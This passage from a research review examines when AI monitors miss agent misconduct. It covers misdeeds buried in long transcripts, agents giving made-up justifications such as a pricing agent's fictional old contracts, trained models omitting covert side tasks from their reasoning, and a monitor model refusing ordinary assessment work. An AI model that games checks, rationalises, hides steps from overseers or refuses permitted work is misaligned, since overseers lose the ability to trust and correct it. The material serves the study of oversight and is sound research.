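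The gap shrank sharply with length for two of the four faults, the near-identical address and the split transfer. For the other two, the wrong person and the forbidden budget, it was small at every length, so padding can't be the main reason the monitor failed on those. The split-transfer cases are also weak evidence about padding, because in the longest group inserted events made up only 6% of those transcripts, compared with more than half of the near-identical-address ones.

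Some monitors gave no score at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any of the split-transfer transcripts shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help launder money. It also refused 80% to 87% of the longer ones, so length did not cause this serious blind spot.

A gap between average scores doesn't determine the catch rate either. Suppose every innocent transcript scores 2 and malicious transcripts average 1.5 points higher. If every malicious transcript scores 3.5, a threshold of 3 catches them all without a false alarm. If half of them score 5 and half score 2, the same threshold catches only half, and lowering it to 2 also flags every innocent transcript. The gap's fall to zero in long sessions is still a problem, because it means innocent sessions look as suspicious as malicious ones on average. An overseer who lowers the threshold to catch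 more malicious sessions will then also flag more innocent ones, at about the same rate.

### Failed retrieval, distraction and sheer length

A monitor can misjudge step 137 in a long transcript in at least three ways. It may fail to retrieve the passage, so that it reaches a verdict without considering the sentence about hard-coding. Similar material elsewhere may distract it. The length of the input may also impair its reasoning even when it has retrieved the right sentence. Researchers have tried to separate these causes in general studies of long inputs.

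Chroma kept the question and the planted sentence the same and varied only the amount of other text. Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question had less in common with the planted sentence. Adding one distractor, a sentence on the same topic that doesn't answer the question, also lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further. Distractors hurt performance more in longer texts.

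Monitors probably face the harder versions of this test. The question "Did the agent do anything harmful?" shares almost no wording or meaning with a line of code that returns three delivery charges. A coding transcript also contains many things that resemble the cheat, such as temporary values, abandoned fixes and edits to test files. GPT-4.1 mini finds a planted fact anywhere in a million tokens, according to OpenAI's tests, but in one small test of monitors it missed many cases of deliberate underperformance in transcripts of at most 150,000 tokens.

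*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer inputs make models perform worse even when they can retrieve the relevant information. Each input began with the evidence for a problem and ended with the question, with unrelated essays in between. Models had to solve the problem in one run and recite the evidence and question word for word in another. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

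Du and colleagues then removed the distraction step by step. They replaced the essays with blank space, moved the evidence next to the question and finally masked the filler so the model could not use it, leaving only the distance between evidence and question. Small open-weight models did worse in every variant, losing at least 7.9 percentage points on each task with 30,000 masked tokens. Larger commercial models generally lost less with blank space, and the researchers could not run the masking test on them. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone lowers performance.

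Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes part of that conclusion. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in text of varying length and asked five small models for the code. Neutral filler barely lowered accuracy for four of them, and one stayed at 96% or better up to 32,000 tokens. That model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the same space was filled with statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. Masking the filler was a poor control for length. At 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered the model's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Liu attributes this to the long gaps that masking leaves in the numbering of positions, which never occur in training.

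Liu explains the effect of rivals through attention, the weights that set how much a transformer draws on each earlier token when it computes the next. The weights add up to 1, so tokens compete for them. If the evidence has the score s\* and every other token j has a score sⱼ, the share of attention on the evidence is

a\* = exp(s\*) / (exp(s\*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

Take an invented case in which the evidence contributes 1,000 to this sum, each neutral token 0.01 and each rival statement 900.

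| What surrounds the evidence | Share of attention on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 30,000 neutral tokens | 77% |
| 30,000 neutral tokens and 1 rival | 45% |
| 30,000 neutral tokens and 5 rivals | 17% |
| 800,000 neutral tokens | 11% |

One rival hurts performance more here than 30,000 neutral tokens do. In one of Liu's models, the right answer stayed almost as likely until the measured share of attention fell to about 35%, then became much less likely. Across all five models, this share predicted failures far better than length did. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this is a correlation.

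Liu's result may not carry over to very long transcripts. Liu's longest inputs had 32,000 tokens, and the last row of the table shows that tokens that are harmless in the thousands can have a harmful combined effect in the hundreds of thousands. The result also doesn't rule out an effect of length on reasoning. When Liu added about 4,000 tokens of filler to multiple-choice questions, neutral text lowered one model's accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

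The Fellows Program tests can't separate these causes, because harmless coding sessions add both length and rivals. The tests do rule out the explanation that the monitors couldn't recognise the planted commands as harmful, since they did so when the transcript ended immediately after the commands.

### Padded transcripts and real ones

Both monitor studies lengthened transcripts by adding material. This isolates the effect of padding, but the effect may be larger or smaller in real sessions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on constructed cases, testing their after-the-fact monitors on transcripts built to contain a harmful action.

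The error could be in either direction. A command attached to somebody else's session may stand out because it is unrelated to the work around it, whereas the pricing agent's lookup table is part of its job. Chroma found signs of this in one of its two collections of text, where models had more trouble finding a sentence that matched the topic of its surroundings. But joining unrelated sessions may also make monitoring harder, because the monitor has to work out which user asked for what. Chroma also found that coherent text was harder to search than the same sentences in random order, so one continuous session might be harder to monitor than several joined together.

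Neither study settles how well monitors read long chains of thought. Yang and colleagues withheld the agent's reasoning, and the planted commands in the needle test were tool calls. Reasoning might be easier to monitor, because a sentence such as "I'll hard-code the three values" states what a monitor would have to infer from a command. It might also be harder, because traces contain many bad ideas that the model considers and drops, and the monitor has to pick out the one it carries out.

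Most of the misdeeds were short and local, apart from the split transfers. The Fellows Program researchers expect that attacks spread over a whole session could be even harder to detect, but they did not test any.

Qi and colleagues provide some evidence from agent runs without added filler. They gave models, including the three from the Fellows Program tests, a complete failed run and asked for the earliest error that caused the failure. On 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps, GPT-5.4 named the correct step 10% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so 17% of the time. On 400 customer-service and other tool-use runs averaging 29 steps, the same models were correct 42%, 45% and 53% of the time, respectively. In two older collections of runs, average accuracy also fell as runs got longer.

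These errors are honest mistakes, not misdeeds, and finding the decisive one gets harder with length because there are more steps to choose from. A random guess is right once in 29 tries in the shorter runs and once in 120 in the longer ones. A monitor only has to flag the session, not name the exact step. The coding runs may also be harder to judge at any length. The study does show that little of a real transcript is neutral filler. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. A monitor looking for one cheat in such a run must set aside many steps that look wrong but don't matter.

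Longer records can even help the monitor when the agent itself produces the extra length, both in single traces and in whole runs. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that covert side tasks were generally easier to detect in longer agent runs.

### Better ways to read the same text

Giving the monitor a larger reasoning allowance usually raised its catch rate in the Fellows Program tests. The exceptions were Opus 4.6, which did not use the extra allowance, and GPT-5.4, which gained nothing from it on transcripts that began with padding.

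Checking more often also helped. The researchers ran the monitor on the transcript so far after each action, or after a random sample of actions, so that some calls came soon after the misdeed. For the pricing agent, sampling 10% of actions means an average delay of nine steps, so only about 1,350 tokens follow step 137 when the monitor first reads it. With a single call at the end of the session, 9,450 tokens follow it, and in a session of several thousand steps the difference could be hundreds of thousands of tokens. But frequent checks can't shorten what comes before the misdeed, and the monitors missed more cases even when all of the padding came first.

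A remedy that takes less compute is to insert a reminder after each tool call for the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped with the obvious planted commands but not with the subtler firewall cases when they had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens, with mixed results. Training on real transcripts with planted one-line attacks greatly improved its performance on the needle test, but that test closely resembles the training data. The improvement on the firewall cases with padding in front was not statistically significant. They also tried mock company logs, in which the model had to check spending against an approval policy. The best version helped slightly on the needle test but made the model worse on the firewall cases. The researchers consider neither dataset good enough for training a monitor.

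Another option is to have the monitor read less in each call. Participants in a 30-hour research sprint tried this in the small test where GPT-4.1 mini, reading whole transcripts, had missed many cases of deliberate underperformance. They split 553 agent transcripts into chunks of 20 messages, had the same model score each chunk and kept the highest score. Chunking caught about 93% of the missed cases in one category, 86% in another and 45% in a third. Taking the highest score can increase false alarms, but there were none on 293 innocent transcripts. In two other categories, with 70 transcripts in total, neither method caught anything. The participants tried only one chunk size and one rather weak model.

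Yang and colleagues split the monitor's work between two models. The first reads the whole transcript and writes a ledger, a short structured record of the relevant facts, such as whom the user wanted to pay and whom the agent paid. The second sees only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. Beyond 50,000 tokens, this restored Sonnet 4.5's gap to more than 1.5 points for most of the faults. Results on the forbidden-budget cases improved for all seven models, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex faults. The neutral wording of the first stage also prevented the refusals over split transfers, but sometimes the resulting ledger was a plain list of payments that the second model did not rate as suspicious.

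Du and colleagues successfully used a similar division on ordinary problems, having a model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised one small model's score on mathematical word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most about 4 percentage points on a standard long-context test. Qi and colleagues combined summaries of distant steps with a rule that the model must quote both the error and whatever it contradicts. Their system found the decisive error in 24% of the long coding runs, compared with 17% for the best model with a single prompt.

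The ledger results deserve less weight than the others. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each fault, so the first model was told what kind of problem to look for, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour. Three of the four prompts also asked for a pass or fail verdict, so the first model did much of the judging before the second model saw anything. For a fair comparison, the study would have needed to give a single-stage monitor the same specific question, which it did not do. The improvement may come mostly from asking that question. An overseer of the pricing agent would have had to think beforehand to ask whether the code treats any of the test orders differently from a real customer's.

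## Can a plausible justification change a monitor's verdict?

Even if a monitor finds step 137, the pricing agent's story about old contracts may persuade it to approve the lookup table. In experiments, a small monitor approved answers after reading the reasoning behind them, though it had flagged the same answers when it saw them without the reasoning. A stronger monitor rarely made this mistake, and access to an agent's reasoning has raised catch rates where the agent's actions are ambiguous.

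### A model that argues its way around its instructions

Howe and Carroll (2025) provide the most direct test in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they gave it questions with two options and, in separate training runs, rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky option, a smaller payoff now or a larger payoff later. The model reasoned before each answer, but the rewards did not directly depend on the content of its reasoning.

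Howe and Carroll then tested the models on about 60 new questions per setting, this time with written principles in the prompt that opposed the training. A model rewarded for recommending the immediate payoff, for example, received principles that favoured long-term benefit. As training went on, the models broke the principles more often in all five settings, and increasingly argued in their reasoning that the principles allowed it. One model chose the immediate payoff, citing a principle of helpfulness, and dismissed the larger later payoff with "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so lead to social change.

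Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach. It is a kind of rationalization and requires no plan to deceive a monitor. The model has learned one goal in training, its prompt gives it a conflicting one, and its argument obscures the conflict.

The prompt encouraged such arguments in the four settings with two options, because it asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before working through the principles. Howe and Carroll also tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the principles. With this prompt, the models obeyed more often on average, but in most settings obedience still fell and motivated reasoning still rose over training, though less smoothly.

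### The same answers without the reasoning

Howe and Carroll tested whether these arguments work on a monitor, using Llama 3 8B without the extra training. They gave it the principles, the reasoning and the answer, and had it judge whether the answer respected the spirit of the principles.

When the monitor approves an answer that breaks the principles, the reasoning may have persuaded it, or the monitor may have misunderstood the task. To tell which, Howe and Carroll ran the monitor again on the same answers without the reasoning. For an answer that breaks the principles, the two runs can produce four combinations of verdicts.

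| Verdict on the answer alone | Verdict with the reasoning | Effect of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flags it | Flags it | None, caught both times |
| Flags it | Approves it | Misled the monitor |
| Approves it | Flags it | Helped the monitor |
| Approves it | Approves it | None, missed both times |

Howe and Carroll counted the cases in the second row, and the count rose over training in every setting. The monitor had shown it could recognise these violations, so confusion about the task can't easily explain why it approved them.

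That rise doesn't by itself show that the arguments became more persuasive, because the figure is a count rather than a share of violations. If the reasoning always misleads the monitor in a fifth of violations, and the model goes from breaking the principles in 10 of 60 cases to 50 of 60 during training, the count rises from 2 to 10 even though the arguments are no more persuasive. The count also leaves out the third row, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning did more harm than good overall. Some verdicts may also have flipped by chance, since Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

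The result depended heavily on the monitor. When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google, as the monitor, the reasoning misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, regardless of how long the monitored model had trained.

Howe and Carroll don't regard this as a full solution, because companies commonly use small monitors to save time and money. They also doubt that it would help to have a small monitor read everything and pass suspicious cases to a larger one, because the small monitor wouldn't pass on a case that the argument had led it to judge harmless. The objection about cost seems too strong for this model, though, because Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, chose the same Gemini model as their main monitor for offering the best balance of sensitivity and cost. An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter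 agent can't show whether an affordable monitor would be effective against a much more capable agent, which is the harder question.

### How well the judge recognised motivated reasoning

The claim that motivated reasoning increased rests on another model's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also used as the judge here, rated each trace from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers rated 50 traces on the same scale. The researcher's and the model's ratings matched exactly in 27 cases, were within one point in 46, and were at opposite ends of the scale in one.

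Howe and Carroll then reduced the ratings to two classes, with 1 and 2 as genuine and 3 to 5 as motivated, and calculated Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both raters call half of the traces motivated, they will agree on half of them by chance. Agreement on 90% then gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The actual kappa was 0.80, which researchers usually regard as strong agreement.

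The check is fairly narrow, because all 50 traces came from one round of training in one setting and only one person rated them. It also covers only the ratings of the reasoning, not the monitor's verdicts on the answers. Those verdicts are easier to check in the four settings with two options, because anyone can see which option the model recommended.

### An honest record of bad reasoning

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Howe and Carroll point out that a faithful trace can still mislead. Suppose the pricing agent actually convinces itself that the old contracts exist and writes the lookup table for that reason. The trace then records its decision accurately and completely, but the contracts still don't exist. A monitor that accepts the trace without checking its claims will reach the same mistaken conclusion as the agent.

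Making traces more faithful would therefore help with omission but not necessarily with rationalization. Howe and Carroll note that their tasks did not require a chain of thought, and they leave open whether models rationalize less on tasks that do.

A monitor can also excuse something that the model openly admits. Yang, Wu and colleagues tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions with added misleading cues, such as a hint in the metadata. In one case, a model wrote that it had relied on the metadata, and the monitor called this a reasonable use of the information.

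However, the monitor in that study more often made the opposite error, flagging models whose answers the cue hadn't changed. The measure of this error reached 54.7% for one model, but it's only a rough guide to the false-alarm rate because it multiplies the monitor's overall flag rate by the share of unchanged answers. Longer explanations also lowered the measured rate at which the monitor missed cue-driven answers, so reading more reasoning doesn't simply make a monitor more lenient.

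### Plausible context and padding of the same length

Adding a justification makes a trace both longer and more plausible, and Howe and Carroll's control removes the extra length and the plausibility together. Length probably had little effect on their result. They limited responses to 1,024 tokens during training, and if the test responses were about as long, the monitor had far less to read than in the studies that padded transcripts to 50,000 tokens or more.

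*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) separated the two factors in a test of prompt-injection detectors. Prompt injection plants instructions in a document, email or web page to hijack a model that reads it. A detector scores the text before the model sees it, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

Biswas surrounded harmless-sounding injected instructions with either a coherent, ordinary document or neutral padding. The two kinds of filler had the same length, up to 600 characters, so length can't explain a difference in scores between them. With 600 characters of filler, a detector called ProtectAI-v2 gave the instructions an average attack probability of 0.007 in the coherent document and 0.600 in the padding. Only the second average exceeds the detector's alarm threshold of 0.028.

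Another detector, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, scored the instructions near zero whatever the context. According to Biswas, it reacts to harmful wording, which these instructions lacked, so the score was already too low for the context to reduce it much.

The test is only partly relevant to traces. These detectors are small classifiers that produce a score without reasoning about the text. Six hundred characters is about the length of one of the pricing agent's 200 steps, so the result has little bearing on very long transcripts. The ordinary documents contained no justification for the planted instructions and only made the surrounding text look normal, which is closer to burying than to rationalization. Still, the result shows that innocuous text can affect a detector through its content, not just its length, so tests with meaningless filler may underestimate its effect.

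Biswas also found that the detectors were confident when they were wrong. Across the tests, the attacks they missed had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007. An overseer who sends only uncertain cases to a stronger reader would not send these. Howe and Carroll expect the same problem with a persuaded monitor.

A general-purpose language model used as a detector missed 80% of the injections that change a model's behaviour without harmful wording. It usually still scored them higher than benign documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

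### Do model judges favour longer answers?

If length alone made text more convincing, a long trace might change a monitor's verdict without a good argument. The closest evidence comes from model judges, language models that grade or compare other models' answers.

Longer answers get better ratings in several recent studies. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that answers twice as long scored an average of 0.59 points higher and ranked 1.31 places better. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when the judge picked a winner between two answers that people had rated as equally good, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), judges from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families favoured longer responses by 6 to 11 percentage points, but a model trained specifically to score responses did not.

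Longer answers often contain more useful material, though, and comparisons between different answers can't separate the value of that material from a taste for length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this with a short argument. Suppose a judge responds to an answer's apparent quality,

apparent quality = θ + c·x

where θ is the real quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's bonus for elaboration. Now raise θ by some amount for every elaborate answer and lower c by the same amount. Apparent quality stays the same, and so does every predicted verdict. A judge with a large bonus and a judge that correctly sees better content in the elaborate answers are indistinguishable, however many comparisons we collect.

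Writing the same content at two lengths avoids this problem. Both versions have the same θ, which cancels when the judge compares them, leaving only the length bonus and any preference for whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order separates these two effects.

Studies that control for content suggest that the kind of extra text matters more than the amount. Xu and colleagues lengthened answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but contained no information, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer version in every pair, but it marked answers down for obvious filler. Across 15 judge models, the preference for empty elaboration was strong in several inexpensive models and weak or absent in most frontier models, although some of the frontier results come from only one or two sets of answers.

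Current judges can even penalize padding too heavily. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had a model add redundant sentences to one of two answers. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed 13% to 20% of their verdicts when the better answer was padded, despite instructions to ignore length. They changed only 1% to 4% when the worse answer was padded. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding instead.

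Two other studies add to the picture:

- Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. Three of five judges preferred the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Formatting swayed four of the five judges more than length did.
- Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in 21 judges. They used a single prompt and switched off the judges' built-in reasoning, and they warn against concluding that the bias has disappeared.

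The way an answer is presented can change a judge's verdict. In a 2026 study, Lukassen and colleagues had a model rewrite one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the judges changed 29% to 40% of their verdicts. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not account for the whole effect.

The same judges did respond to the substance of an argument. When nonsense replaced the reasoning in the better answer but the correct conclusion stayed, they switched to the other answer 89% to 97% of the time. However, the nonsense was blatant, and one price calculation included unicorn horns. Finding one false premise in a long, otherwise sensible argument is much harder.

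None of these judges was being used to detect misconduct, so one that favors elaborate answers won't necessarily miss a cheat in an elaborate trace. The studies do make it unlikely that wordiness alone will sway a modern monitor. Text that seems substantive is a greater risk, especially when the monitor is weak.

### When the reasoning gives the agent away

METR's January 2026 comparison shows how much access to an agent's reasoning can help a monitor. METR gave agents a main task, such as a machine-learning exercise, and a side task to complete without attracting attention, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. METR described only the main task to the monitor, which estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing something else. To make the catch rates comparable, METR set each threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of runs without a side task.

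| Agent | Average catch rate without the reasoning | Average catch rate with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These are corrected figures from July 2026. METR originally reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, rather than 28. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be smaller because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because the monitors already caught it so often from its actions.

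METR didn't push the agents to disguise their reasoning, so their traces could discuss the side task openly and give the monitor evidence that the actions may lack. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the answer already revealed the violation in every case they counted, and the reasoning added only an excuse. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither shows what would happen if an agent took an ambiguous action and argued well for it.

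METR's monitors sometimes generated an innocent explanation for an agent's behaviour themselves. GPT-4o detected that an agent had run a tool that searches a computer for security weaknesses, but reasoned that this might be part of the main task, which was to get a secret out of another model. METR reports that monitors quite often detected the offending behaviour but didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag. Withholding the agent's reasoning from the monitor wouldn't prevent that kind of mistake.

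More capable monitors generally caught more side tasks. When the reasoning was hidden, an agent's chance of getting away with the side task tended to rise with its capability relative to the monitor's. METR measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The trend is tentative because METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks.

Including the reasoning also made some transcripts too long for the weaker monitors' context windows. METR's main results count these cases as showing no suspicion. This affected 23% of the runs given to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The catch rates in the table, however, include only runs that the monitors could process.

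Shiromani and Richter (2026) found in *A False Average* that a monitor's accuracy over a whole pool of reward hacks hides its weakness on cases where the reasoning is the only evidence. Suppose the actions reveal 80 of 100 cheats and the other 20 show only in the reasoning. A monitor that catches all 80 but only 5 of the other 20 still has a catch rate of 85%.

### How much an excuse should count

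A monitor should treat an explanation as evidence only to the extent that honest and cheating agents differ in how often they would give it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of cheating after reading = odds before × P(explanation if cheating) / P(explanation if honest)

Suppose the monitor assigns an 80% probability to cheating based on the pricing agent's code alone, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then reads the agent's explanation about the old contracts. If 80% of cheating agents that write such code would give an explanation of this kind, and 90% of honest ones would, the explanation multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The odds fall to about 3.6 to 1, and the probability falls only to 78%. The explanation is weak evidence because cheating agents would give it almost as often as honest ones.

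Now suppose the monitor wrongly assumes that only 10% of cheating agents would offer such an explanation. It then uses a ratio of 0.11, and its estimate drops to 31%. If it flags sessions above 50%, the explanation stops it from flagging this one.

An admission has the opposite effect. Suppose the code is ambiguous and alone suggests a 20% chance of cheating, but the agent then writes that it can't find the fault and will hard-code the three values. If half of cheating agents would write this but only 1% of honest ones would, the likelihood ratio is 50, and the probability of cheating rises from 20% to 93%.

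Reading the reasoning therefore helps most when the actions are ambiguous and the trace contains something that an innocent agent would rarely write. It hurts when the actions are already suspicious and the monitor gives too much weight to claims in the trace that any agent could make. The harm comes from misjudging the text, since a monitor that used the right likelihood ratios would do no worse on average for having read it.

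An overseer could limit that harm by running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and flagging a session if either run does. This would catch every case in which the reasoning changed the verdict of Howe and Carroll's monitor. As with taking the highest score over many chunks, the drawback is more false alarms, here up to twice as many. And if the code itself looks harmless and the agent's story about the contracts is convincing, both runs may approve the session. The monitor would then need evidence from outside the trace, such as the shop's contract records.

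## Can a model keep a step out of sight while reasoning at length?

The pricing agent wouldn't need a story about old contracts if it could leave the lookup table out of its chain of thought. In experiments, models already omit acts like this, mostly when the act takes little thought. An act that needs a lot of written reasoning is much harder to leave out.

### How well models control their own reasoning

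Controllability is how well a model can shape its chain of thought to meet an instruction. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported scores for 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words that the problem naturally calls for. The score is the percentage of chains of thought that follow the instruction. Frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that a monitor was watching raised their scores slightly.

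Scores fell when the models reasoned for longer, but some decline would occur even if a model's skill never changed. If the pricing agent had an independent 99% chance of following the instruction at each step, it would get through 20 steps without a slip 82% of the time, 200 steps 13% of the time, and 2,000 steps almost never.

This arithmetic applies to an instruction that the agent can break at any step, like the one about lower case. But most steps give the agent no reason to mention the hard-coded charges. If only 3 of the 200 steps involve the three test orders, an agent with the same 99% reliability per step would produce a trace without a slip 97% of the time. A low score on OpenAI's test is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't omit one small thing from a long trace. OpenAI acknowledges that the test covers a narrow set of instructions and could err in either direction.

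In an April research note, METR (2026) reported that fine-tuning raised the scores by an average of 5.9 percentage points, or 5.0 points without the one type of instruction that closely resembled the training material. Even with that gain, the models failed to follow most instructions, so the result can't show much about what a model with real control could hide.

### A model with more control

Yong, Arnav and colleagues therefore trained a more controllable version of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, for *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. It is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to show a suspected fault so they can study it. The training contained no examples of evading a monitor.

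The extra control was still modest. The tuned version complied with about 23% of the instructions on OpenAI's test. It also lost some ability, solving 43% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. That was fewer than the original model solved, but far more than an early version of the organism, which solved just over 1%.

The researchers then gave the models a main task and a side task, and checked whether a monitor could detect the side task from the trace. In one case, the main task was to write a script that added up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the side task was to make the script copy a given line of text into a file of secrets. Nobody told either model to conceal anything. The original model discussed the copying in its reasoning. The organism also wrote a script that copied the text, but it never explicitly mentioned the text in its reasoning.

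The monitor, GPT-5.5, read the main task and the trace, but not the side task or the script. Yong and colleagues scored the results with g-mean², the catch rate times the share of innocent runs left unflagged. They counted a side task in the catch rate only if the model had completed it. For each model, they set the threshold to produce 5% false alarms on a separate set of innocent runs. The last column below estimates the catch rate implied by each average score if false alarms stayed at 5%.

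| Model | Average g-mean² | Approximate catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 | 99% |
| Model organism, not told to hide | 0.68 | 72% |
| Model organism, told to hide | 0.22 | 23% |

The middle row is perhaps the most worrying because the organism, having learned more control over its reasoning in general, stopped mentioning many of the side tasks without being asked to hide them. A developer could accidentally cause the same drop in disclosure while training a model to reason in a particular style. Yong and colleagues don't know why the effect spreads from style to disclosure, and they haven't tested whether reinforcement learning would also produce it.

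The organism writes shorter traces than the original model, which could make its side tasks harder to detect, but the difference remained when the researchers compared traces of similar length. The organism also kept doing the side tasks. When the main task was coding problems, both models completed 95% to 97% of the side tasks, whether or not they had been told to hide. The original model's score changed fairly little when it was told to hide, presumably because it lacked the control to obey.

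In a second group of tests, which had no side task, the monitor had to judge from the trace whether a hint, a remembered fact about the user or a misleading suggestion had influenced the answer. When told to hide the influence, the organism scored close to zero in several of these tests. The drop was especially large on a test of personal advice, where the original model scored close to 1.

Having the monitor think harder barely helped. On science questions with a physics problem as the side task, the researchers raised the GPT-5.5 monitor's reasoning effort from low to extra high. Its score rose from 0.53 to 0.56 on traces of 250 to 499 tokens from the organism instructed to hide. More effort can help a monitor interpret a vague sentence, but it can't help the monitor find a sentence the model left out.

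### Hidden tasks that need written reasoning

Protection held up much better when it came from a model's need to write down its reasoning to complete a task. To measure this, Yong and colleagues had the organism attempt each physics problem 20 times without a chain of thought. They classed the 75 problems it never solved as needing written reasoning, and 50 that it solved at least once as solvable without it. They then used both kinds as side tasks.

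Without an instruction to hide, the organism's average score was 0.16 below the original model's on problems it could solve without writing, but only 0.07 below on problems that needed writing. The instruction to hide lowered the score on problems that needed writing when traces were short, but the score approached the maximum again as traces grew longer.

Twenty attempts separate the two kinds of problem only roughly. If the organism solves a problem without a chain of thought 10% of the time, it will still fail all 20 attempts 12% of the time. Some of the 75 problems probably didn't need a chain of thought, so the true difference between the two kinds may be larger than the gap between 0.07 and 0.16.

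Programming tasks gave a similar result. The organism hid practical programming exercises mainly in short traces. Detection remained high for both models when the hidden task was a problem from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, whether or not they were instructed to hide it.

The researchers also trained a second organism from Kimi-K2.6, a larger Chinese open-weight model, and ran it as an agent in 17 simulated settings. The monitor again saw only the reasoning. When nobody told the agent to hide, the score approached 1.0 in the longer runs, meaning the monitor caught nearly every completed side task and raised few false alarms. The instruction to hide lowered the score mostly in the shorter runs.

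In one of those runs, the main task was to tidy up a company's spam filters, and the side task was to set up automatic deletion of a security notice without drawing attention. When told to hide the side task, the organism wrote only about spam in its reasoning, and the monitor gave that reasoning a suspicion score of 0.01. The original Kimi model wrote that it had to do the side task subtly, and its reasoning scored 1.00. The organism couldn't keep the side task out of its tool calls, though, which included the notice's sender and described the rule as one that deletes sign-in emails. The omission worked on a monitor that read only the reasoning, but a monitor that read the whole transcript would at least have had this evidence.

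Yong and colleagues did not randomly assign run length. Runs are longer when the tasks take more steps, and a side task that takes more steps gives the agent more chances to reason about it. So the near-complete detection in long runs doesn't show that the same small side task would be easier to detect if the agent had more unrelated work to do.

### Long traces that stayed hard to monitor

Longer reasoning did not always make the organism easier to monitor. When the main task was mathematics or coding and the organism was instructed to hide, it was difficult to monitor even in long traces. In the tests with hints and suggestions, the researchers elicited longer reasoning under the same instruction, and the scores stayed low.

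Whether a long trace revealed the side task probably depended on what the extra reasoning was about. When the main task was mathematics, the side tasks were small computer jobs, such as changing a file. The mathematics made these traces long, and more algebra gave the model no new reason to mention the file. When the side tasks were Codeforces problems, the traces were long because the hidden work itself took a lot of reasoning. This explanation fits the results, but Yong and colleagues didn't test it by varying the length of the main-task and side-task reasoning separately.

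If it is right, the pricing agent resembles the mathematics case, because nearly all of its trace is about looking for the fault. The trace's length would then offer little protection against an agent that had learned not to mention the table.

Such an agent would need both long reasoning and strong control, and Yong and colleagues say that building a model organism with both is still an open challenge. This is mildly reassuring about current models, but it also means that nobody has yet tested the combination that matters most here.

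### Asking the model to be transparent

A model that can control its chain of thought can also make it more informative. Yong and colleagues instructed the models to reason openly about the side task, or to state whether a hint or suggestion had influenced the answer. The organism's score generally rose. It recovered to about the original model's level on a test with hints to science questions, and exceeded that level on a test with misleading suggestions. Scores that were already high had little room to improve, and the organism's score fell modestly on the personal-advice test.

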